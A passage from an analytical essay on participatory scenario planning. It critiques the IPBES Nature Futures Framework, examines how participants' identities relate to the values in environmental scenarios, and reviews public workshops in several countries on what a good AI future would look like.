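| Dynamic Natures | Between nature as culture and nature for nature | In the middle | Towards Half Earth | Most extreme post-growth |

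Arcology and Sharing through Sparing end up close together on protected areas. People in Arcology protect wild nature for its own sake, while people in Sharing through Sparing do so largely because human life depends on it. The most useful lesson of the exercise is probably that people can want the same policy without sharing the same values, and negotiators can look for such overlaps.

Other placements in the table depend partly on where the stories sit relative to one another. The team made Dynamic Natures the post-growth extreme because it sits opposite Optimising Nature, the green growth extreme. Sharing through Sparing became the Half Earth extreme because it sits opposite the culture corner, even though its people set no percentage for strict protection and those of Arcology strictly protect more than 70 per cent of natural areas. Durán and colleagues concede that most of the stories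 could fit almost anywhere between green growth and post-growth, and that another team might have placed them slightly differently. So their results don't show that someone who loves both wilderness and tradition has to oppose economic growth.

The triangle also covers only people's relationship with nature. In both Arcology and Sharing through Sparing, governments put security ahead of privacy, and in Arcology, people get most of their well-being from virtual reality. Someone could share the values of Arcology's corner of the triangle and still hate the life it describes. Durán and colleagues acknowledge that the stories reflect their own views and expertise, and they want future exercises to track the assumptions each participant brings.

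### What Indigenous participants said

It is partly fair to object that experts drew the triangle before hearing from many of the people it was meant to include. Indigenous and local communities had representatives in Auckland, and the group that combined spiritual values with Indigenous culture envisioned Indigenous peoples having sovereignty over their lands and knowledge. But the triangle was already in print when IPBES held online dialogues about the framework with Indigenous peoples and local communities in September and October 2021, and their task was to review a draft. The work also depended on a fairly small circle of researchers. Carolyn Lundquist and Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen both co-wrote the Auckland report, the 2020 paper and the six stories.

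*Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop on scenarios and the Nature Futures Framework* (compiled by Bates, Immovilli and Schoolenberg, 2021) is the record of the dialogues. The participants thought the framework could help people write scenarios based on different values. They also said that, for many Indigenous peoples, relations between humans and nature aren't so geometrical. The framework's triangle has a top and a bottom, which can unintentionally suggest that one value ranks above the others. They would have preferred a circle. A participant from the Philippines said that Indigenous peoples might belong in a big circle inside the triangle, because they often hold all three kinds of value together. The centre of the triangle is the only area for which the task force had decided not to write a story.

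The dialogues also produced an argument for keeping the corners separate. A participant from the Philippines pointed out that communities face both conservationists who would exclude them from protected areas and people who tell them they have too much land and should give it up for economic development. These values conflict, and if communities could see their own values mostly in one corner, the triangle might help start a conversation.

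A participant from Canada described Indigenous peoples as caught between companies that overexploit the land and "fortress conservation", which aims for no human footprint. The task force's Arcology story comes uncomfortably close to fortress conservation. Everyone lives in cities, and people willingly accept limits on where they can go. Governments would have to remove any community that wanted to stay in its forest, which would violate the rule that a corner must be compatible with the other two perspectives. Durán and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming consent, so the story gives no guidance on what to do when people refuse.

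In 2023 the IPBES plenary asked for an in-person workshop. It was held in May 2025 at Subic Bay in the Philippines, on the ancestral lands of the Aeta Magbukun, an Indigenous people whose community the participants visited. An IPBES expert panel chose the participants from nominations. In *Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop on Scenarios of the future*, Alangui, Ballard and colleagues (2025) report that participants saw the framework as a possible starting point for working with several values, but again judged the triangle "overly simplistic". Participants said its three kinds of value don't convey how deeply nature, culture and spirituality connect. They also objected to the name of the corner meant to suit them best, "nature as culture", because it seems to treat nature and culture as two separate things.

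The participants also objected that scientists often expect Indigenous communities to supply knowledge for an existing framework, then reject whatever doesn't fit. They asked IPBES to explore other frameworks, including some that come entirely from Indigenous and local knowledge. They still saw a role for science. A participant from French Polynesia said that some traditional rules may no longer hold because the environment is changing so fast, and described projects that combine local knowledge with modelling to anticipate outbreaks of a starfish that damages coral reefs.

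Participants at both workshops questioned the idea that the future is a destination. In 2021 a participant from Mexico said that scientists often look for end points, while many Indigenous peoples think of time as moving in great cycles and hope for something like equilibrium. At Subic Bay a participant from New Zealand quoted a Māori proverb about walking backwards into the future. This is a problem for normative scenarios in general, because they start from a chosen end state.

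### The border, and the defence

The border of the triangle excludes some futures by definition, and IPBES and the task force draw it in slightly different places. IPBES counts a future as positive if nature and its benefits improve from at least one of the three perspectives. Under that wording, a reserve that brings back wildlife but evicts the villagers could qualify. Durán and colleagues would presumably exclude it because it infringes on the other two perspectives. They accept that the border often depends on the place, and say that deciding where to draw it requires broad participation.

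Participants at Subic Bay also resisted the expert group's early decision to develop only positive futures. They asked IPBES to add undesirable and business-as-usual futures to show the risks and the need to act. One breakout group, mostly from Latin America, sketched its own scenarios, which ranged from communities that adapt creatively and have strong economies to communities that lose their identity and connection to the land.

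IPBES concedes some of this, saying that the framework, like all tools, has limitations and may not capture every worldview. The version that governments welcomed in 2022 has a second drawing beside the triangle, with examples of other ways of understanding people and nature. Bands and dots join the two drawings to show that their connection is too complex to map point by point. IPBES also stresses that the three perspectives overlap, since many cultures include a belief in nature's intrinsic value, so nobody has to choose a single perspective. Perhaps its best defence is that the triangle gives relational values, which earlier assessments often neglected, as much space as the other two kinds.

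This defence deals fairly well with the worry that the framework forces people into its corners, but less well with the complaint that the framework separates things that belong together. The second drawing has no positions on it, so researchers who want to compare scenarios have to use the triangle. IPBES admits that current scenarios and models aren't well adapted to the second drawing, and Alangui and colleagues report that participants found its treatment of Indigenous and local ideas underdeveloped. Worldviews that don't fit the triangle are therefore represented in the framework but have little influence on the modelling. After the workshop, the task force was due to develop its guidance further, and the team writing IPBES's second global assessment planned to draw on what participants had said.

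### Could something similar work for AI?

None of these IPBES documents proposes a triangle for AI, so any lesson for AI scenarios is an inference. The separation between a minimum standard and the choices above it is the part most likely to transfer. A group that followed IPBES would write several futures that all meet a minimum standard but appeal to different people. One might centre on prosperity, another on human relationships and another on keeping people in control, and each would have to be tolerable to those who preferred the others. Policies that appeared in several futures would be good candidates for early agreement.

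The seeds method would probably transfer too, because participants can start from something they know and don't need to be forecasters. Participants at the Subic Bay workshop, for example, thought AI might help preserve and translate Indigenous languages, but they worried about who would own the data and wanted communities to check the results. A group could treat that use of AI, with those conditions, as a seed and work out what the world would look like if it spread. The drawback is that seeds have to exist already. Superintelligence doesn't, so a workshop that relied on seeds might describe a pleasant future full of familiar tools and miss the possibility that worries the AI Futures Project most.

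An AI version of the triangle would need different corners. "Nature for nature" has an equivalent only if AI systems matter for their own sake, which people dispute. Designers could choose other values, such as safety, fairness and abundance, but in a triangle, more emphasis on one value always means less on another, and it isn't obvious that a safer future has to be less fair. Any three values would also leave others out, as IPBES's triangle leaves out privacy.

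The hardest part of using the triangle for AI would be drawing its border. The task force could take its minimum standard from goals that governments had already agreed, and hardly anyone wants dead rivers. AI has no equally detailed set of agreed goals, and some of the deepest disagreements are about the border itself, as the reactions to Plan A's handover showed. If the organisers decided whether superintelligence belonged inside the triangle, they would settle that dispute before anyone else had a say. It would be better to let each group draw its own border and then look for futures that fall inside all of them.

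To avoid the order of events that Indigenous participants ran into, the organisers of an AI exercise could also ask people how they would arrange their hopes before drawing any diagram, when its shape would still be easy to change.

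## Does it matter who is in the room?

Indigenous participants in the IPBES workshops objected to a framework that experts had already drawn up. People who argue for open participation usually assume that a different group would have produced a different framework, because scenarios reflect their makers' values. Harmáčková and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the values in their 257 environmental scenarios with the kinds of people who helped make them. They found a link, but it was less consistent than advocates of participation might hope.

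### Sorting values and people

The 257 scenarios come from peer-reviewed papers that IPBES collected for its 2022 assessment of the values of nature. Most cover a local area or a single country. The team read each scenario and recorded whether it contained any of ten features. Three were reasons for valuing nature: intrinsic, instrumental and relational. The other seven were the things people valued:

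- nature itself
- material benefits, such as food
- regulating benefits, such as clean air and water
- non-material benefits, such as scenery
- individual well-being, such as health
- societal well-being, such as good governance
- cultural well-being, such as identity and spirituality

Before they started, the coders practised separately on the same scenarios and compared their answers.

Among the things people valued, material benefits appeared in 88 per cent of the scenarios and cultural well-being in 25 per cent. Instrumental values appeared in nearly every scenario, far more often than intrinsic and relational ones, partly because of how IPBES chose the scenarios. IPBES accepted only works that covered nature, its benefits to people and people's quality of life, and that also discussed values. These criteria ruled out the vast majority of existing work, including any story about wilderness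 that ignored its benefits to people.

The search may also have favoured the rarer values, which are the intrinsic and relational ones. *IPBES VA Chapter 5. Systematic review of association between values of nature* (Harmackova, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) lists the search terms, which were all in English and included "stewardship", "love" and "harmony". Experts then cut 610 papers to 78, partly by dropping those that didn't address values. Intrinsic and relational values could well be scarcer in environmental scenarios as a whole than in the reviewed papers.

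The team also recorded who helped make each scenario. Individuals such as farmers and other residents took part in 47 per cent of scenarios, governments in 39 per cent, communities and citizen groups in 37 per cent, experts and academics in 32 per cent, and businesses in 26 per cent. Households and "others" were rare, and one scenario could involve several groups. The figure for experts looks too low, because these are all academic papers and researchers must have been involved in every one. The category presumably counts experts whom a paper describes as contributors, and misses some of the researchers who ran the workshops and wrote up the results.

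### Five common mixtures

Ten features can combine in about a thousand ways. The team simplified this by looking for sets of three features that often occurred together, which they called value archetypes. An algorithm picked the five archetypes that together fitted the most scenarios, 243 of 257.

| Archetype | Its three features | Scenarios | A typical story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Material benefits, individual well-being, instrumental value | 184 (72%) | People pursue profit in lightly regulated markets |
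| Planned conservation | Material benefits, regulating benefits, instrumental value | 133 (52%) | Planners balance food production against clean water |
| Conservationist | Regulating benefits, individual well-being, instrumental value | 110 (43%) | City residents enjoy parks that cool and clean the air |
| Fixing for society | Regulating benefits, societal well-being, instrumental value | 88 (34%) | Local agencies protect the environment with engineering |
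| Pristine ideals | Nature itself, societal well-being, intrinsic value | 58 (23%) | People restore native species or create a protected area |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a scenario can fit several archetypes. Seventy-eight scenarios fitted only the Individualist archetype, by far the most common pattern, while just 12 fitted only Pristine ideals.

None of the five archetypes includes relational value, although about a quarter of the scenarios do. The team compared co-designers with archetypes rather than with single features, so we can't tell from the results who brings relational values into a scenario. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether inviting people with long ties to a place changes the scenarios.

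### How lift works

Communities helped to make more than a third of the scenarios, so they will overlap with every archetype to some extent by coincidence. The team used a measure called lift to allow for this. Lift is the number of scenarios in which a group and an archetype occur together, divided by the number you would expect if the two were unrelated:

expected overlap = (scenarios involving the group × scenarios fitting the archetype) ÷ all scenarios

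lift = observed overlap ÷ expected overlap

For example, experts helped make about 82 of the 257 scenarios, and 58 scenarios fit Pristine ideals. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 18.5 scenarios (82 × 58 ÷ 257) to have both. If the team had found only 12, an invented figure, the lift would be 12 ÷ 18.5, or 0.65, meaning the combination occurred about a third less often than expected. A lift of 1 means no link, and 24 shared scenarios would give a lift of 1.3.

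Lift doesn't show how much of a difference is due to chance. In this example, chance alone would typically move the overlap by about three scenarios in either direction, so 12 would be a noticeable but not overwhelming shortfall. For small groups, lift is almost useless. Households helped to make about 11 scenarios, so the expected overlap with Pristine ideals is 2.5. An overlap of two would give a lift of 0.8 and three would give 1.2, so a single scenario could reverse the finding.

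The same people also usually make all the scenarios in a study. The full IPBES database has 460 scenarios from 159 studies, or about three per study, so a few unusual workshops could shift the results quite a lot.

### What they found

Experts and academics were less likely than expected to have worked on Pristine ideals scenarios, while governments and communities were more likely. Experts were more likely than expected to have worked on Individualist scenarios, although Harmáčková and colleagues note that academics commonly describe Individualist values as less likely to lead to a sustainable and just future. When the team repeated the analysis on 437 scenarios, including some from outside academic journals, governments and communities were more clearly linked to Pristine ideals.

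Businesses worked on Individualist scenarios more often than expected, but also on Pristine ideals scenarios, where they usually worked alongside governments and citizen groups. The mix of groups involved may matter more than any one group's outlook.

The results for individuals fit less well with the case for participation. Farmers, residents and people who use an area for recreation were the largest category, and they had no particular link with any archetype. If ordinary people reliably brought broader values into scenarios, we'd expect to see it in this group.

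Experts can also write about many values without help. Thirty scenarios fitted all five archetypes, and experts and academics quite often wrote these alone. Many of the 30 dealt with conservation, sustainable farming or development that benefits local communities, and their writers often called them "win-win" or "desirable".

These 30 make up more than half of the 58 Pristine ideals scenarios. The shortage of experts in Pristine ideals probably comes mostly from the other 28, where nature's intrinsic value appears without the full set of benefits to people. If so, experts do write about intrinsic value, but they tend to include it in futures where everybody gains.

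Fitting all five archetypes is easier than it sounds, because a scenario needs only seven of the ten features and the coders recorded whether each was present, not how much it mattered. A future that promises timber profits, clean rivers, healthy citizens and thriving wildlife would qualify even if its authors never said what happens when a logging company wants the last old forest. A community's scenario that puts the forest first would fit fewer archetypes but show more clearly what the community would give up.

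### Other explanations

Harmáčková and colleagues think the link between communities and Pristine ideals reflects how co-designers expect values to lead to decisions, and decisions to outcomes. They rightly warn against treating it as evidence of communities' favourite future, because co-designers don't usually say which of their scenarios they prefer.

The organisers' choice of topic could also explain both who is invited and which values the scenarios express. Pristine ideals was more common in local scenarios than in larger-scale ones, and it's much easier to invite residents to a meeting about their own valley than to one about a continent. If a project sets out to restore a native forest, its organisers will probably invite the people who live nearby, and the stories will probably value the forest for its own sake, even if a consultant writes every word. A project on national crop yields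 will attract agronomists and produce stories about food.

The categories are also coarse. An "expert" could be a forester, an economist or an anthropologist, and the papers seldom specify which, so a room of anthropologists would be classed the same as a room of economists.

Across the full set of 460 scenarios, IPBES found no relationship between the variety of people involved and how deeply a scenario dealt with values. Whether the project's leaders had intended to include values seemed to matter more. This doesn't contradict the 2025 study, which examined which values scenarios contain. But a leader who cares about intrinsic values probably also invites a wider range of people, so the leader could be responsible for part of the link measured by lift.

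A better test would have separate groups of experts, officials and residents write scenarios for the same place and date, with the same instructions. If their scenarios still contained different values, the topic couldn't be the reason.

### Do good values lead to good futures?

Advocates of participation often also claim that scenarios with a wider range of values lead to better futures. In *The role of values in future scenarios*, Harmáčková, Yoshida and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in the 460 scenarios. They studied the values of the people imagined in the scenarios, not those of the people who wrote them.

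IPBES sorts scenarios into seven families. In the three bleak ones, Regional Competition, Inequality and Breakdown, people care mainly about their own wealth, health and security. In Business as Usual and Economic Optimism, where growth and technology are supposed to solve environmental problems, people have similar priorities but also care a little about things like clean water and scenery. The last two, Global Sustainable Development and Regional Sustainability, end well for both nature and people. Their inhabitants hold a more balanced mix of values and put society's well-being ahead of the individual's.

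Environmental scenarios show what the researchers who wrote them believe about values, but they are weak evidence of how values affect outcomes, because the writers chose both the values and the ending. Someone who thinks greed destroys forests will write a story in which greedy people destroy a forest. *AI 2040: Plan A* similarly assumes that the American government makes only good choices, then describes how well things could go.

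The bleak families account for only about 10 per cent of the 460 scenarios, so there is little evidence about which values accompany failure. In the 2025 study, sustainable futures appeared in four of the five archetypes, all but Individualist. Scenario writers apparently think that quite different values can lead to a sustainable future.

Most of the scenarios contain little about whose values win, and they tend to treat the people of the future as one group. IPBES found nine scenarios in which powerful people gain, and these contained only instrumental values and mostly ended badly for nature and people. It also found ten in which less powerful people gain, and these had a wider mix of values and mostly ended well. Nineteen scenarios are far too few to settle anything, but they suggest that scenario writers could ask more often whose values win.

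The IPBES figures also allow a rough check on whether it matters who takes part. Holders of Indigenous and local knowledge helped to make 114 of the 460 scenarios. Of these, 62 per cent belonged to the two hopeful families, compared with 53 per cent of all scenarios. The split between the two families differed more. Regional Sustainability, with local government and less material lifestyles, made up 45 per cent of their scenarios and 28 per cent of the total. Global Sustainable Development, which relies on international cooperation, made up 18 per cent of theirs and 25 per cent of the total. These participants may have preferred local solutions, or they may have been invited to local projects.

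### Being present and having a say

People at the same workshop can have very different amounts of influence over its results. In *Participatory scenario-planning in place-based social-ecological research*, Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues (2015) looked back at 23 projects they had run in 17 countries. They recruited the cases through colleagues, so the sample probably leans towards researchers who believe in the method, but they discuss its problems openly.

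The projects involved 14 to 167 people, with an average of 52. Participants wrote the storylines in 10 projects and researchers in eight. Facilitators came from the research team in 21 projects. The authors thought that the researchers' authority had weakened participants' sense of ownership in five projects, and that too much guidance had made the results repetitive or less creative in four. The scenario titles sometimes reflected who wrote them. Participants came up with "Doom and Gloom" and "Slow Boil", while researchers named two scenarios after Queen songs.

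Eight of the projects built their scenarios by combining two main factors, and all eight contrasted some version of conservation or careful management with unchecked growth or industry. These places may well have faced that choice, but it's also how environmental researchers tend to see the world, and all 23 projects used existing scientific knowledge to help identify what would drive change. If researchers have already chosen the two factors, a farmer who thinks the main issue is whether her children will stay in the village can only describe that as a side effect.

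In eight projects, powerful groups such as industry, large landowners and decision-makers were missing or poorly represented, which made the results less credible. If a mining company is absent, for example, the participants may agree on a future they all like, but the company will still decide what to do with the mine. In three projects, people with little power were reportedly absent, and discrimination against women was a particular problem. Four projects involved people whom local decision-makers usually exclude, such as women and the young.

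Participation also varies in depth. Barnett and colleagues, who reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios, rated each one on a four-level scale:

| Level | What participants could do | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, choose between or comment on what researchers gave them | 21 | Experts in 19, a mixture in 2 |
| Include | Change scenarios that researchers had started | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, a mixture in 6, AI language models in 2 |
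| Collaborate | Help create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, a mixture in 7 |
| Own | Design the process and control the outcome, at least as equals | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

In the remaining three papers, the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone. The ratings cover English-language papers in one digital library, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that other coders might have made different choices.

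The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what people need and value, and Barnett and colleagues found that these papers tended to use the shallowest level of participation, consultation. Consultation is poorly suited to this aim, because participants can only react to futures that somebody else has thought of. Papers that aimed to empower marginalised groups tended to involve participants more deeply. In one of the five papers at the top level, members of the ovaHimba, an Indigenous people in Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed what technology they would like there.

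A project can also give people partial control. In one paper, researchers proposed a future for smart-home devices to social housing tenants, who changed it and then imagined how it would work in their own homes. In about a third of the 59 papers, researchers watched or listened to people and then wrote the scenarios themselves. These scenarios can be faithful to what people said, but the researchers still decide what to keep.

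Barnett and colleagues didn't record which values each scenario contained, and Harmáčková and colleagues didn't record how much control each group had. In the 2025 study, a scenario that residents wrote from scratch and one they only helped revise could both count as made with residents. If residents only helped revise many of the scenarios, that might explain why individuals had no visible effect on the values. Or residents may have had plenty of control but wanted much the same things as everyone else.

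## What do people outside the field say a good AI future looks like?

It isn't clear from the environmental scenarios whether residents and experts want different futures. Since 2024, researchers and officials in several countries have asked people, most of whom don't build AI, what they would like it to do. The answers overlap a good deal. People want better schools, less inequality, more time for one another and someone they trust in charge. They disagree about whom to trust and about the place of work in a good life. The futures they describe rarely involve the superintelligence that *AI 2040: Plan A* is about.

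### Better schools and a skate park

One of the most hopeful answers comes from a Berlin workshop on how AI might change liberal societies by 2036. SCRIPTS, a research cluster that studies those societies, ran it with a science-fiction bookshop on a Friday afternoon in May 2026. Anyone interested could sign up by message, according to the invitation, SCRIPTS's *Contested Futures* (2026). Seventeen people took part. SCRIPTS's account of the day, *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), mentions a PhD student, a pensioner who used to work in IT, and someone who runs AI for a firm in Bavaria. The participants split into three groups to write a dystopia, a utopia and something in between, all of which had to be plausible and concrete.

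*On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes how five participants in the utopia group, coached by the political scientist and science-fiction expert Isabella Hermann, began by listing what they wanted from AI. They wanted fair and efficient healthcare, lessons that leave teachers more time for discussion, and digital assistants that help people deal with public offices. They also wanted a ban on business models whose algorithms divide society. Then they sketched a day in the life of Kai, a teenager with close relationships and an active part in civic life, for whom AI works mostly in the background. Kai's town builds a skate park in record time because AI has removed the bureaucracy.

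According to SCRIPTS, the group had to repair politics before it could imagine any of this, so it broke up monopolies, socialised the profits of technology companies and introduced a basic income. Hermann's article mentions none of these steps. Someone who read only her article would think the group wanted well-behaved technology and good teachers, while someone who read only the SCRIPTS account might think it wanted a different economic system. Both accounts may be accurate, but readers' impression of what a group wants depends heavily on who writes up its vision.

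Schools were also the main subject of a larger set of discussions. In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) report on 76 people who met in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in July and August 2024. The sessions lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan. Each small group first used AI to make a greeting card about its city. It then chose one of three topics (education, public services, or arts and culture) and mapped what might follow if AI became normal in that area. The participants rated the risks and benefits, agreed on an aim, and reasoned backwards from a future in which they had achieved it.

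Ten of the 14 groups chose education, including all five in Nigeria. The German and Japanese groups mostly wanted teaching that adapts to each learner. The Nigerian groups wanted students and teachers to get better results despite the school system's limitations. Groups in all three countries wanted AI to make something more accessible, usually knowledge or public services. They also wanted to keep what people already value, such as books, art and each other's company.

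Every group included AI in the future it described. Groups in all three countries also named workers who might lose out, such as teachers, public employees and, in Nigeria, booksellers. The Japanese groups thought AI could lighten teachers' workload but also take their jobs.

### Robots or bread

The wish for access looks different where people can't afford a phone that runs the latest software. For *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues (2026) worked in Ocean View, a Cape Town township where the apartheid government resettled people it had forced out of their homes. A local youth organisation recruited 24 residents for three full-day workshops between October 2024 and February 2025. Local artists opened each workshop with their impressions of AI, including a robotic dance and a painting of infinity. The residents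 tried existing tools, then designed their own.

Most of their designs dealt with everyday problems. One group imagined a fingerprint lock that warns the household when someone is at the door. Another designed an app that would help people enrol in a course or apply for a job. It would work without the internet, speak the local Afrikaaps, and print a plan to take away. A third wanted to clean dishwater and water crops with it. In the final workshop, residents designed an offline hub that writes CVs and a translator that also gives directions in places that ordinary maps leave out.

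Participants repeatedly raised price. One asked whether to put 50 rand "towards the robot" or towards bread. In Berlin, the group with the in-between scenario imagined children at one school learning with a free public AI while richer parents elsewhere paid for better models, which the Berliners saw as a warning about inequality. In Ocean View, though, people asked for something close to a free public AI that worked offline.

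The two places also differed on work. The Berlin utopia included a basic income, and in *Plan A* citizens receive a large dividend because machines do nearly all the jobs. Ocean View residents mostly wanted help getting into work. One wanted job sites to take into account that she needed a job close to home. Another said the township has one high school and many pupils drop out to support their families. People who have trouble finding work would understandably want AI to lead to a job, and it would be a mistake to assume that money alone would satisfy them.

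Some older residents feared losing their role as guides to younger people, who learn from their mistakes. One worried that if AI became smarter than they were, "we will become valueless". Money can't replace this role, which is a relational value in IPBES's terms because it is a particular place in other people's lives. Among artists, dancers felt fairly safe because new moves appear every day, while a musician said the industry was panicking about software that copies voices.

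For *Imagining the Future of the Dairy Industry* (2025), Kuhn, Warui and colleagues ran two-day workshops in Kenya with 60 small-scale farmers, 49 of them women, in the local language, Gĩkũyũ. The farmers first described the dairy industry they expected in 2050, then the one they would choose if they had the power and resources to do anything. On the second day, the facilitator described a world where robots dominate milk production, and each group acted out a story about it for a grandchild. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that AI could improve the farmers' lives, but only with education, partnerships and institutional support. Women had particular difficulty benefiting from AI.

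### Who should be in charge

Nearly everyone in the three-country dialogues wanted some regulation. Only one participant, in Germany, thought a good future with AI needed none. They disagreed about whom to trust with making AI safe, and could name several institutions:

| Most trusted to make AI safe | Nigeria | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international institute run by experts | 55% | 70% | 74% |
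| The national government | 52% | 39% | 52% |

In Nigeria, the most popular answer was the companies that develop AI, with 72 per cent. This counts against the assumption that the public everywhere wants protection from big technology firms. The most likely explanation is that the Nigerian participants have little trust in their institutions. Of these participants, 93 per cent trusted government institutions in general very little or not at all, whereas 61 per cent of the Germans trusted theirs a lot. Even so, some Nigerians suggested that the government develop its own AI tools, which would be easier to regulate.

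The participants' attitudes to AI differed much less. Nigerians were the most positive, averaging 4.15 out of 5 against 3.95 in Japan and 3.88 in Germany, but differences that small could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. National politics probably affected the answers more than enthusiasm for AI did. The German groups talked most about regulation, soon after the EU passed its AI Act, while the Japanese groups wanted to make sure that rules didn't stifle innovation.

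Professionals can agree on the future they want and still disagree about control. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for which 75 people registered. Just over half were academics, and the rest came mainly from nonprofits, industry and government. Many already worked on open software or AI ethics, so they are outsiders only in that most don't work for AI companies. The organisers asked them to imagine the world they wanted in ten years. Their visions had a lot in common, including economic justice, human connection, democratic control of AI, personal autonomy and a healthy environment.

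Participants agreed less when they moved on to what to do. One group called openness "compulsory" in its list of actions, but also said that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities. One proposal would have shielded developers of open models from legal risk, while another would have made developers liable for foreseeable harm. In IPBES's stories for nature, people with different values could want the same protected areas, whereas people in this workshop endorsed the same values but wanted incompatible laws. Smith and colleagues had designed the workshop to bring out differences and did not push for consensus. They found most of the conflicts by comparing the proposals afterwards, so the participants may not have noticed some of them.

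In 2025, a local radio station reported that some local governments in Washington State were using AI without clear policies. Snohomish County responded with a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents met over three weekends and spent more than 1,000 hours in total on the work. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental impact of data centres, and how AI could make county services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, with strong consensus.

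The number of residents is uncertain. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026) gives it as 29, perhaps because some dropped out. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the county council recognised the assembly's work in July, but this does not mean it adopted the proposals.

The assembly judged policies rather than whole futures. It was asked how the county should use AI, which leaves out most of what *Plan A* and the Berlin group were arguing about. A county can't decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, and it is hard to say who could besides governments or perhaps a global assembly. But the residents rejected at least 16 proposals, and the other exercises gave people much less reason to reject anything.

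### Specialists and everyone else

None of these exercises put the same questions to AI specialists and the general public, so they can't show how far apart the two groups are, but there is some indirect evidence. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) reviews earlier research and reports that men, younger people, and people with more education or higher incomes tend to be more positive about AI. Researchers also expect these groups to gain most from it. People on low incomes and members of ethnic minorities, who may suffer most from its harms, are the least likely to engage with it. The review also cites research in which AI developers were too optimistic about their own systems, even ones that performed fairly badly.

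If that is right, a group of AI specialists will probably be more hopeful than the public about what AI can do, but they may be no less worried. Kokotajlo, a specialist, fears a catastrophe even if governments follow *Plan A*.

The two differ most clearly in what they talk about. *Plan A* is mainly about superintelligence. Participants in Berlin and in the openness workshop looked about ten years ahead and imagined AI as a tutor, an assistant or a shared public resource. They may have thought superintelligence unlikely, or it may not have come up. The Kenyan workshops show one way to find out. The facilitator there described an unfamiliar future, then asked people what they thought of it. An organiser could do the same with a handover of power to AI, and ask whether people would want it on any terms.

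### How much weight the answers can bear

The organisers of every exercise settled a good deal before anyone arrived:

| Exercise | Who took part | What the organisers had settled |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, SCRIPTS | 17 people, mostly volunteers | Which group had to be hopeful |
| Three countries, Hohendanner and colleagues | 76 volunteers, selected for a mix of age, gender and knowledge of AI | A starting point in which AI was already in normal use |
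| Ocean View, Oluwatuyi and colleagues | 24 people invited by a local organisation, 12 by the end | That the solution would be an AI system |
| Kenya, Kuhn and colleagues | 60 farmers recruited by community leaders | The year 2050, and a future with robot farms |
| Openness workshop, Smith and colleagues | 75 people, invited or nominated | That openness was the way to a better future with AI |
| Snohomish County, New America | 40 residents chosen at random | That the subject was the county's own use of AI |

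People who volunteer for a day about AI tend to be interested in it. In the three-country dialogues, 54 of the 76 participants had a bachelor's degree, and Hohendanner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was rather educated. This selection also affected the futures that participants described. Eight of the 14 groups listed people who are uninterested in AI or averse to it among the obstacles to their good future. Some of those people would presumably prefer a future without AI in schools, but they were unlikely to volunteer.

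The starting question probably made AI harder to reject. Groups that chose education began by asking what would happen if personal AI learning companions became standard. Their worksheets said that the aim need not involve the technology, and Hohendanner and colleagues find it noteworthy that every group kept it anyway. But leaving AI out would have meant abandoning the world the groups had spent hours exploring. Oluwatuyi and colleagues are more critical of their own method and suggest that future workshops let people imagine solutions without AI. Several of the Ocean View ideas hardly need it, since panic buttons are a fairly old invention and building a school could also solve the school shortage.

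Kieslich and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having 106 Americans each write a short story online about the future effects of chatbots, good or bad. Nobody could dominate a discussion or had to agree with the others. But the writers first read a description of what chatbots can and can't do. The researchers also asked for creative, believable and plausible stories and promised an extra $2 for the best tenth, which gave writers a reason to leave out dull hopes and wild fears.

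The Berlin utopia also took only about an hour. Hermann reports that one participant was deeply moved because he had never before thought so positively about the future. That is a good result, but an hour leaves little room for objections. For example, the skate park is built quickly because the bureaucracy is gone, but that bureaucracy would have included the procedure for neighbours to complain about the noise.

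Hardly anyone opposes most of the hopes that recur in these exercises, such as fair healthcare, human connection or a say in how AI develops, so a group can agree on all of them without learning what its members would give up for them. The Berlin group didn't have to say whether it would accept slower medical progress in return for breaking up the companies that pay for the research, and Ocean View residents didn't have to say whether they would accept less privacy for a free assistant. These gaps also affect whether the results are precise enough to use. The person who came closest to facing such a trade-off was deciding whether to spend 50 rand on the robot or on bread, because he didn't have 100 rand for both.

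People can also wish for too little. The Kenyan project began when two community leaders wondered why an area with so much milk made no cheese. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the farmers thought of cheese as a "rich man's product" and so beyond what they could hope for. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people in hard circumstances may scale down what they want to what they think they can get. Similarly, when people without a reliable internet connection ask for a chatbot that works offline, that may be the future they want most, or only the most they expect to get.

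## How can conflicting values be written down without averaging them away?

Suppose an organiser has run workshops like those in Berlin and Ocean View and found three groups among the participants. Group 1 cares most about growth, Group 2 about work and Group 3 about equality. The organiser describes three futures. In X, machines do nearly all the work and everyone lives on a large dividend. In Y, governments limit AI to the level of a good assistant and people keep their jobs. In Z, a public agency runs AI and gives everybody the same service. Each group scores each future from 0 to 10.

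| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (growth) | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Group 2 (work) | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Group 3 (equality) | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Worst score | 0 | 2 | 3 |

X has the highest total, although Group 2 thinks it is worthless. Someone who saw only the totals would think the participants found all three futures about equally acceptable. If the organiser picks the future with the highest minimum score, that is Z, which no group scores below 3.

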